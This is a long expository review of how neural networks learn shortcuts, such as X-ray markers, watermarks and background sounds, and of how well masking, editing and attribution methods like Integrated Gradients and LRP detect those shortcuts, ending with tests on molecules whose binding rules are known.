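Removing the core feature and testing whether a network can still find the answer can help detect cues that hold everywhere. Tsue and colleagues removed all the breast tissue from their mammograms and trained a network on what was left, the small printed markers that state which breast the image shows and from what angle. The network had an AUC of 0.691 on the American images and 0.542 on the British ones. American images without a marker were about twice as likely to show cancer as those with one (2.6% against 1.2%), so a missing marker was informative. The two rates were close in the British images.

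A researcher who wanted to know what predicts breast cancer would instead have learned something about a radiology department's habits from this experiment. It shows that a model trained on whole mammograms could use the markers, but not that it does. Deleting the markers did not solve the problem. The model with the paradoxical AUC of 0.945 came later, after the team had removed everything outside the breast from its images.

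Zhang and colleagues isolated cues that cropping can't remove, such as sharpness and contrast. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from 2011 to 2016, before COVID-19 existed, split them at random into two groups and altered the sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn about sharpness but nothing about disease. When they applied it to COVID-19 collections, it separated positive from negative patients on COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84, and a second network that had learned only contrast reached 0.81. On the three outside collections, both networks stayed between 0.45 and 0.56. The method therefore identified COVIDx as a risky training set without a COVID-19 model.

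In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid parts of images more systematically. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection and made five versions of each: the full image, one with the lungs blacked out along their outline, one with a rectangle covering the lungs, one showing only the area inside the outline, and one showing only the area inside the rectangle. The rectangles matter because blacking out the lungs along their outline still reveals their size and shape. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all five.

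With the lungs hidden behind a rectangle in both training and testing, the AUC was still at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were using information beyond these three. Networks trained on full images, as they ordinarily would be, did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, cut out along their outline. This was true for all five conditions in the study.

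Some of this could reflect real signs of disease, since fluid collects at the edge of the lungs and an enlarged heart remains partly visible when only the lungs are hidden. To check, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read a sample of the masked images. Of 35 instances of disease in images with the lungs hidden, the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart. This suggests that the networks mostly used features that a trained reader would not recognise as signs of disease.

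A network trained on full X-rays may also do poorly on a cut-out lung because it has never processed one, so the low scores on lungs alone are weaker evidence than the high scores on images without lungs. Networks trained on images without lungs did poorly on American X-rays, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.63, as expected if they had learned local cues. But networks trained on cut-out lungs did about as badly, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.60.

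In one case in the same study, masking revealed no shortcut. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, a hollow inside the disc. On 1,345 photographs from the Chákṣu collection, networks given only the disc, cut out along its outline, had an AUC of 0.78, while those given images without the disc had 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask. A model that used no shortcuts would produce much the same pattern.

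The researchers then varied the size of the masks in one group of patients at a time. When they enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images, even slightly, the AUC of the disc-only model jumped to 1.0. The model was responding to the size of the visible region, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Because the researchers changed the mask and not the disc, the result only raises the suspicion that models trained on full photographs use disc size. It does show the main weakness of masking, which is that it cannot separate a shortcut from the core feature when both are in the same place.

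### Changing one cue

Editing a single image avoids many of these difficulties because the patient, the label and the hospital stay the same. If the prediction changes, the edit caused it. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. For the negative image, the network's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, which raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect than the markers.

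The prediction for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. The marker was therefore one cue among several. Another was the position of the shoulders. They tended to sit at the upper edge of the positive images, and moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners also raised the prediction. These demonstrations on single images show that the cues affect the network, but they don't measure how much of its overall score depends on them.

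Cutting and pasting works for markers but not for diseases. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image editor that adds a named disease to an existing chest X-ray and is designed to leave the rest of the image unchanged. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six diseases the team kept in the study, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of cases.

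The team took X-rays with no abnormal findings, added one disease, and recorded how a model's predictions for the other diseases changed. In every model they tested, adding one disease raised the predictions for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs (edema) changed the prediction for hernia. The models seemed to have learned that sick people tend to have several diseases at once, which is true in a hospital's records but doesn't help determine which disease a patient has.

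However, the edits sometimes added signs of diseases that nobody had requested. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show edema and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show other diseases. Some of the extra predictions therefore correctly described the edited images. This explanation works less well for hernia, since the radiologists rarely saw unrequested diseases that were medically unrelated.

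Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on real NIH X-rays together with edited copies. Off-target predictions mostly disappeared. On held-out NIH data, the AUC was 0.901 for edema and 0.746 for pneumonia, up from 0.766 and 0.678 for a model trained on real NIH images alone. The gains on PadChest, which neither model had trained on, were smaller and less even. The AUC there rose from 0.784 to 0.898 for hernia but only from 0.664 to 0.675 for pneumonia, and it fell from 0.841 to 0.833 for lung masses.

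It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing shortcuts, because the editor relies on an image generator trained on another large collection of X-rays, so the edited copies also brought in outside information about what diseases look like. Retraining also introduced a shortcut in the opposite direction. Each edit added a single disease, and the new model tended to underpredict a disease when another was present.

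### Background sounds

Sound recordings allow cleaner edits because an experimenter can mix an event and a background from separate clips. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) assembled 16,378 such mixtures, for example coughing over a vacuum cleaner, with the background 8 decibels quieter than the event. They used the mixtures to test few-shot classification, in which a model gets one or five labelled examples of each new class and must sort other clips into those classes.

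In the matched condition, the examples of a class and the clips to be classified had the same backgrounds. In the changed condition, the events stayed the same, but the backgrounds were different and could also appear with other classes. One standard method averages the examples of each class and assigns a new clip to the nearest average. With five examples per class and a 12-layer network, its accuracy fell from 79.3% in the matched condition to 68.9% in the changed one. With one example, it fell from 59.5% to 55.5%. More examples improved accuracy in both conditions but widened the gap, perhaps because the average of several clips represents their shared background more strongly.

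A changed background might make an event such as a cough harder to hear, which would lower accuracy even if the models had learned no shortcut. The researchers therefore also tested clips with no background. Accuracy was higher than with changed backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. Nothing in these clips could mask the event, so the drop in accuracy from matched backgrounds suggests that the models had been using the background to identify the class.

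### Larger pretrained models

Using larger models did not remove the problem in these tests. Abu Ayoub and colleagues repeated the experiment with large pretrained audio models, including Qwen2-Audio-7B, an audio-language model with seven billion parameters. They left each model's weights unchanged, used it to turn sounds into lists of numbers, and classified those lists with various methods. The table shows accuracy with five examples per class, first for the averaging method and then for Proto-LP, which processes all the unlabelled clips together and passes labels between similar ones.

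| Network | Averaging: matched and changed backgrounds | Proto-LP: matched and changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conv64 (four layers) | 71.9% and 61.2% | 56.6% and 54.6% |
| CLAP | 95.3% and 87.0% | 97.4% and 95.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7% and 85.0% | 98.2% and 96.7% |

With averaging, the largest model was far more accurate than the smallest but lost almost as many percentage points when the backgrounds changed. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 5.3% to 15.0%. With Proto-LP instead of averaging, the same model lost only 1.5 points. Its output evidently still contained the information about the event, and much of the failure came from how the last step used that information.

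Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that this happens because a background mostly changes the length of the list of numbers, treated as a vector, and barely changes its direction, so methods that ignore length should be safer. Their results fit this explanation only partly. Baseline++, which compares only directions, still lost 10.4 points with Qwen2-Audio-7B. Proto-LP's advantage may come more from processing many clips at once, which doesn't help someone with a single recording. Seven billion parameters is also small compared with the leading models of 2026, so the experiment doesn't show how those would perform.

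In RoentMod, Cooke and colleagues found similar evidence for images when they tested two foundation models, large models pretrained for many uses. In ElixrB, a vision-language model, adding an unrelated disease to an image raised the predictions for pneumonia and edema by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the most resistant of the models they tested, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 points. Even so, Ark+ had an AUC of 0.877 for pneumonia on PadChest, compared with 0.675 for the smaller model retrained on edited images. Broad training data can make a model much more accurate at new hospitals even if it still uses shortcuts.

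A different kind of check is to look inside the pretrained model for information that could serve as a shortcut. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of chest X-rays in seven pretrained image networks, including the medical vision-language model MedSigLIP. Between six and eight of their 13 detection methods found traces of the patient's sex. But three of the methods also give positive results on random data that contains nothing to detect, and without those three the count is three to five out of ten. Even a clear detection would show only that the information is present, and the model might not use it to make a diagnosis.

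A model's pretraining data may matter more than its size. *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) compared COVID-19 networks pretrained on everyday photographs with networks pretrained on other chest X-rays. The networks pretrained on X-rays lost significantly less performance at new sites and, when the researchers covered parts of the image, depended less on areas outside the lungs.

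## Whether heat maps can show that a model uses a shortcut

Swapping the markers on two X-rays can show that a network relies on them, but somebody has to suspect the markers first. An unexpected bright spot on a heat map might reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. Whether this works depends on what the attribution scores measure and whether they would differ for a model without the shortcut.

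### Integrated Gradients

The most obvious score for an input feature is its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the feature changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where this score fails. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though the output would drop to 0 if x were 0.

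Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, feature i gets the attribution

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is the change in the feature's value from baseline to input. The attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral well.

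For example, a model might output the smaller of its two inputs. With the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line between them are (α, 3α), so the first input is always the smaller one. Raising it slightly raises the output by the same amount, so its gradient is 1 along the whole line. Raising the second input doesn't change the output, so its gradient is 0. The attributions are (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 and (3 − 0) × 0 = 0, which add up to the change in the output, from 0 to 1.

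Changing the baseline to (1, 0) reverses the result, even though the model and the input stay the same. The points on the line are now (1, 3α). The second input is the smaller one for the first third of the line, so its average gradient is 1/3 and its attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The first input is constant along the line, so its attribution is 0.

Attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values, another common basis for attribution, average each input's effect over every possible order of changing the inputs one at a time. From the baseline (0, 0), they give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and his co-authors concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". They do prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points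 out that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

### The watermark on the horses

The best-known success of heat maps used another method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from a model's output score and works back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed into it in proportion to their contributions, until the scores reach the pixels.

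Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to two models that recognised objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that uses statistics of small image patches. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision (a summary of how well a model ranks the images) of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

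In the heat maps for the same photograph, the deep network's scores were concentrated on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were concentrated on a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. The researchers then found similar watermarks on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had reported them, although the benchmark had been widely used for years.

The researchers tested the suspicion by editing the pictures. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

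The deep network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts many heat maps into groups of similar ones. One group of aeroplane pictures had high scores along the borders. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the outermost pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips of sky. Filling the margins differently strongly affected the network's output.

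In both cases a heat map pointed to a possible cue, and an edit then showed that the model used it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) put a watermark on portraits and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. LRP heat maps clearly highlighted this planted cue too. SpRAy was less dependable in their tests and did poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the link between cue and label.

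The horse pictures are weak evidence that heat maps reflect what each model has learned. Two models produced different maps of the same photograph, but the researchers used different LRP rules for each model, which could have caused the difference. They also had no Fisher vector classifier trained on horses without watermarks, and its heat map might have highlighted the corner as well.

### The same watermark with and without a meaning

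Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made the missing comparison. They prepared three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark in the upper part. In the second, 50% of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on held-out pictures from all three versions. The table shows the average AUC.

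| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with 50% of both | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

We can tell that the networks in the first row had learned a shortcut because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The networks in the second row did equally well on all three test sets, so they had no shortcut for a heat map to show.

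The researchers then made a watermarked copy of every plain test picture and computed heat maps for both, using five attribution methods that included Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. For each map, they took the absolute value of each pixel's score, then divided the average in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means the pixels in that area got twice as much attribution as the average pixel.

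The ratio was about 2 when the test picture had the watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever pictures the network had trained on. Clark and colleagues found that the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R² of 0.45 to 0.67), depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the shortcut or had trained on the balanced pictures explained at most 3%. The networks with the shortcut gave the watermark slightly more attribution, and the difference was statistically significant, but it was too small for anyone to recognise in a single heat map.

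R² for training rose to between 0.08 and 0.31 when the analysis included the networks that had never seen a watermark, but these networks gave the watermark the most attribution. Some of that attribution may have been faithful, because the unfamiliar watermark did disturb these networks. Their AUC was 0.90 on plain pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark. Even so, a user who took the highlighted watermark as a sign of a shortcut would have been wrong.

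The heat maps also did not reveal half of the shortcut, the absence of a watermark. In the first version of the collection, a missing watermark predicted a cat as reliably as a watermark predicted a dog, but the empty area where the watermark would have been got only average attribution.

### Edges and bright pixels

To find out what the heat maps reflected, Clark and colleagues compared them with two maps made without a model. One was the picture itself, with each pixel's value as its score. The other came from a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that sums a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero where the picture is uniform and large where brightness changes abruptly. The watermark stood out in both maps, much as it did in the heat maps. The R² for its presence was 0.51 with the raw picture and 0.39 with the edge detector.

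This may be because Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. If the baseline is black, bright pixels like those in this watermark have a large multiplier whatever the network has learned.

The researchers tested this by reversing the numbers that encode brightness, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same and the networks classified them about as well, but a bright watermark now had low pixel values. This reversed the results of three of the five methods. Gradient SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) and one version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less attribution with the watermark than without it. So did Integrated Gradients, except on networks trained without watermarks, where it showed no clear change. An edge detector gives the same result under either encoding,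 so these three methods must have been responding to pixel values more than edges. The other version of LRP and deconvolution still highlighted the watermark, which is consistent with responding more to edges.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures. In one training set, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks learned this shortcut so well that their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the link between brightness and category disappeared. In four of the five methods, the attribution to lightness again depended mainly on how bright the test picture was. Deconvolution did better, because it gave lightness extra attribution in both darkened and lightened pictures only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

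These results cover one kind of small network and the default settings of each method. They also don't show how much attribution the cats and dogs themselves received. But they undermine the common inference that if a heat map highlights a cue, the model has learned to use it. The same weakness could affect training methods that penalise a network for attribution to known artefacts.

### Randomisation tests

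Eight years earlier, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some heat maps resemble the output of an edge detector. They proposed two tests based on the idea that if a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The second test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Because the shuffled labels were unrelated to the pictures, this network could do no better than chance on new pictures.

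Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they still highlighted plausible parts of the picture when the model had been trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, a bird was still recognisable in the heat map after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and when the researchers included them, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

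In a linear model, for example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel by its weight, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the picture. A pixel's brightness determines much of the size of its score, while the sign comes from the weight. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs in their comparison of the cats and dogs networks, which is a reason for caution about the result. Keeping the signs might have separated the networks better.

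Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. A map can change completely when the weights change and still not identify the cue the network relies on.

### Suppressors

Even a faithful explanation could mislead someone looking for shortcuts. Suppose one sensor records a signal y plus interference d, so that x1 = y + d, and a second sensor records only the interference, so that x2 = d. The signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability and is independent of the interference. The best predictor of y is x1 − x2, which recovers it exactly. This predictor gives x2 a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight on x1, although x2 alone doesn't help predict y.

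If y = 1 and d = 3, then x1 = 4 and x2 = 3. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x1 an attribution of 4 × 1 = 4 and x2 an attribution of 3 × (−1) = −3. These add up to the correct answer, 1, but a heat map that showed only their absolute values would give x2 three sevenths of the total.

An input like x2, called a suppressor, carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model will correct for age, and an attribution method will then mark age as important. A scientist might wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease.

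The weight on a suppressor can be larger in magnitude than the weight on the informative input. If the noise in x1 and x2 has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, the best linear model gives x2 a weight of −c × s1/s2 for every unit of weight on x1. With s1 = 3, s2 = 1 and c = 0.8, this is −2.4.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) worked out how popular attribution methods behave in a two-input problem of this kind. Most of them gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues list Integrated Gradients, LRP, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations among the methods affected. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same behaviour in simulations, but says that its effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between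 fields.

Heat maps are hard to use for detecting shortcuts because two very different models can produce the same one. If a heat map highlights a hospital's marker on an X-ray, the network may be using the marker as a clue to the diagnosis, or it may be correcting for differences between the hospitals' machines. Preventing the network from using the marker would remove a shortcut in the first case but make a good model worse in the second. Suppression does not explain the results with cats and dogs, although a translucent watermark could be a suppressor, since a network has to discount it to recognize the dog underneath. Networks trained on balanced watermarks had a reason to learn this correction, yet they gave the watermark less attribution than networks trained without watermarks.

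Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give a feature a score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. This rule would exclude suppressors, and researchers can already check for this association directly in the data. But the rule would also exclude some core features. In the XOR model, neither of the two numbers that determine the label is associated with it on its own, so applying the rule to single features would exclude both.

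### Cues that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin and colleagues recognised the watermark as irrelevant as soon as they saw it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who do not know which cue to look for. Using datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they gave the training images of one class in each dataset an artificial cue: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of the predictions to that class. They also trained normal models for comparison, in which adding the cue moved less than 10% of the predictions.

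When the researchers knew the cue and computed heat maps for images that contained it, the maps highlighted the tag and the stripes but were less successful with the blur. A blurred background has no outline to recognise, and a model may use the background for other reasons.

Someone who doesn't know the cue may examine only images without it. For those images, the heat maps of the two kinds of model were too similar to identify the faulty one reliably. The heat maps also gave false alarms, sometimes highlighting a cue that a normal model didn't use. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with their watermark.

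The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw explanations of its predictions, and a control group saw only the predictions. Heat maps did not help participants identify the faulty models, whether or not they had been warned about possible artificial cues. The only explanations that helped came from a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept chosen by the user, and they helped only participants who had been warned, and only when the cues were visible.

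The researchers concluded that heat maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue if the user examines images containing it and computes the attribution for the class linked to the cue. The false alarms suggest that even then, the user needs a comparison with a normal model, or an edit. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown cues and holds, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective.

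### Attributions as a source of suspects

The horse watermark suggests a more modest use for attributions, which is to identify possible problems that researchers then test in some other way. Sundararajan and colleagues used them like this on a network for molecules, where identical scores for atoms with different neighbours led them to a flaw in the architecture. Missed cues do more harm than false alarms in this procedure, because the later test will expose a false alarm, but nobody will test for a cue that the attributions missed.

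Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, automated the search for possible shortcuts in sound recordings. They trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each class, they built one training set in which every clip of the class also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another in which that sound was absent.

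Their procedure has several steps:

1. It divides a clip into segments of a tenth of a second, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes.
2. It fits a simpler model to these results to estimate how much each segment matters, and keeps roughly the most important tenth of the clip.
3. Six audio-language models describe what can be heard in the remaining sound.
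4. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and extracts recurring concepts that distinguish the class from the others.
5. A concept stays on the list only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio-language models.

To find out which classifiers had learned a shortcut, the researchers tested them on clips with and without the second sound. They scored each classifier by averaging its accuracy on the target class and its accuracy on everything else.

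| Target and second sound | With the second sound | Without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter |
| Bird and wind | 89% | 71% | Continuous sound |
| Car and male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking |
| Dog and clock | 79% | 80% | None |

Four classifiers did significantly worse without the second sound, and the procedure clearly identified the shortcut in three of them. None of the three shortcut concepts appeared on the lists for classifiers trained without the second sound. The dog classifier had not learned a shortcut, and the procedure produced no concept related to clocks for it.

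The phrase "continuous sound" is too vague to identify wind as the bird classifier's shortcut, though someone who listened to the selected segments might recognise the wind. The shortcut may also have been weaker than the 18-point drop suggests, because the clips with and without wind were different recordings, and even a classifier trained without wind did better on the windy ones (85% against 76%).

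This procedure has two advantages over the heat maps in the watermark experiment. Silencing part of a clip directly measures how the classifier's output changes, so a sound isn't treated as important merely because it is loud. For every class, Bolaños and colleagues also had a comparable classifier without the shortcut. A scientist with a single dataset would usually have to judge each concept without such a comparison.

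Some of the concepts were misleading. The list for the applause classifier trained without laughter included "explosion", apparently because the audio-language models misidentified dense clapping. It also included "beep", which probably came from fragments of music that the procedure had cut short. Half of the applause clips the procedure examined contained music, so "beep" could point to a real shortcut that nobody had planted. Checking this would take another test, such as adding music to clips without applause.

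The planted cues were also relatively easy to find, because they were everyday sounds that the audio-language models could name and they occurred in every training clip of the target class. The hum of a particular microphone would be harder to find because it runs through the whole recording, so no short segment stands out.

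## A test with molecules whose binding rule is known

Bolaños and colleagues knew the correct answers because they had planted the sounds themselves. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) also created a test with known answers. It concerns which parts of a molecule make it bind to a protein, a question chemists would like networks to answer.

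Many drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a particular protein. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand, and they call the arrangement of parts responsible for the binding a pharmacophore. A network can learn from past experiments to predict binding. If an attribution method then revealed the pharmacophore, chemists would know which parts of a drug candidate to keep and which they could change. But for a real protein they seldom know how much each atom contributes to binding, so they cannot check whether the explanation is correct.

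### Sixteen invented rules

McCloskey and colleagues took real molecules from the public database ZINC12 and used invented rules to label each one as binding or not. They wrote 16 rules, each using up to four of ten common chemical groups, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Under the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", for example, a molecule binds if it contains a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens (a primary amine), an oxygen atom between two carbons (an ether) and a benzene ring (a phenyl group). The labels followed the rules exactly, so they contained no experimental noise.

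The researchers also tried to keep shortcuts out of the data. For each rule, they sampled equally from every combination of its groups being present or absent. Three groups give eight combinations, and each contributed 1,200 molecules. A network therefore could not use the ether as a sign that the amine was present. The researchers held out about a tenth of the molecules for testing.

They trained a graph convolution network and a message passing neural network on each rule. Both treat a molecule as a graph, using properties of its atoms and of pairs of atoms. They then computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, using a baseline in which every property was zero, and split each pair's score evenly between its two atoms.

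### Attribution AUC

McCloskey and colleagues introduced the attribution AUC to compare these scores with the rule. For a group that the rule requires, they label its atoms 1 and all other atoms in the molecule 0. The attribution AUC is the chance that a random atom labelled 1 has a higher attribution than a random atom labelled 0. For a group that the rule forbids, they reverse the signs of the attributions, because its atoms should count against binding. They average the results for required and forbidden groups, then over all held-out molecules. If a molecule can satisfy the rule in several ways, they use whichever gives the highest value.

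In one molecule tested under a rule that required a phenyl group, the six ring atoms had attributions of 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07. No other atom scored above 0.03, so the attribution AUC was 1. The table compares the attribution AUC with the AUC of the network's predictions (the prediction AUC) for seven of the 16 rules.

| Rule | Graph convolution: prediction and attribution AUC | Message passing: prediction and attribution AUC |
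|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 and 0.98 | 1.0 and 0.99 |
| No primary amine | 1.0 and 0.97 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 and 0.77 | 1.0 and 0.61 |
| Fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 and 0.93 | 0.99 and 0.90 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 and 0.70 | 0.99 and 0.60 |
| (Phenyl and no carbonyl) or (alkyne and no ether) | 1.0 and 0.70 | 1.0 and 0.67 |
| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 and 0.67 | 0.94 and 0.66 |

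The graph convolution network had a prediction AUC of at least 0.99 on every rule. Its attribution AUC was at least 0.97 on the four rules with a single group, but between 0.67 and 0.93 on the rest. Nobody could have told from the prediction scores which rules had poor attributions.

### One altered molecule

An attribution AUC may be low because the network learned the wrong rule, or because it learned the right one but the Integrated Gradients attributions reflect it poorly. McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules to distinguish between these causes.

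One example molecule contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group, and the graph convolution network correctly gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. But some of the attribution fell on atoms in other rings, which have nothing to do with the rule. A chemist with only the test score and this picture would have concluded that those rings help the molecule bind, and might have kept them in every new drug candidate.

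The researchers changed the highlighted atoms and inserted one more carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still has all three groups, so it binds according to the rule, but the network's predicted probability of binding fell to 0.20. The change would have made no difference to a network that computed the rule, so the error was in the network, and the attributions had correctly pointed to it. In another molecule, the researchers replaced a highlighted double bond between carbon and oxygen with a single bond. The molecule still satisfied the rule, but the probability fell from 0.97 to 0.018.

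They found at least one such molecule for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high. This is good evidence that the networks had learned wrong rules, but weaker evidence that attributions reliably locate the errors. They chose the alterations by hand, and some networks may be easy to fool whichever atoms are changed. They did not report altering low-scoring atoms to check for this, whereas DeGrave and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping random patches of an X-ray.

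The held-out set didn't reveal the fault because it came from the same database and was balanced in the same way. Balancing removed the correlations among the amine, the ether and the phenyl group, but not their correlations with the rest of the molecule. Suppose that in most ZINC12 molecules with all three groups, the amine is close to another ring. A network that relies on this arrangement will do well on held-out molecules but fail on one where an extra carbon separates the amine from the ring. The researchers could have prevented this by balancing other fragments too, but they would have had to know which ones.

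### A test for real data

With a real protein, nobody knows the rule, but chemists often have a hypothesis about it. McCloskey and colleagues propose using the hypothesis to test the dataset:

1. Write the hypothesis as a rule about fragments.
2. Take the molecules from the real experiment and replace their labels with the ones the rule gives.
3. Train the network on these labels and compute its attribution AUC.

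If the attributions miss the rule even though it determines every label, they are unlikely to reveal it when the labels come from a real experiment. If the attributions fail this test, the researchers recommend a simpler or more strongly regularised model, or more varied molecules.

They tried this on ligands for ADRB2, a receptor that some asthma drugs act on. They hypothesized that, to bind, a ligand needs a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain leading to a positively charged amine. Labeling molecules by this rule gave 934 that bind and 14,290 that don't. The network's prediction AUC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, far below the 0.5 of a random ranking. Only the charged amine consistently stood out in the attributions. Guided by this, the researchers altered a binding molecule so that it broke the rule, and the network's predicted probability of binding fell only from 0.999 to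 0.995.

The test can reveal, before a chemist interprets any attributions, that her data cannot distinguish the hypothesis from something simpler. It cannot show whether the hypothesis is true, because the labels come from the hypothesis itself. A pass applies only to that rule and that network.

### Why the wrong fragments stand out

Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, looked for the source of such errors in simpler models. They wrote four binding rules that each required three molecular fragments. For each rule, they trained naive Bayes, logistic regression and random forest models on the fingerprints of 600 binding and 600 non-binding molecules. A fingerprint is a list of ones and zeros that records which small fragments a molecule contains. Many of the models had very high AUCs but poor attributions, so the problem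 is not limited to deep networks.

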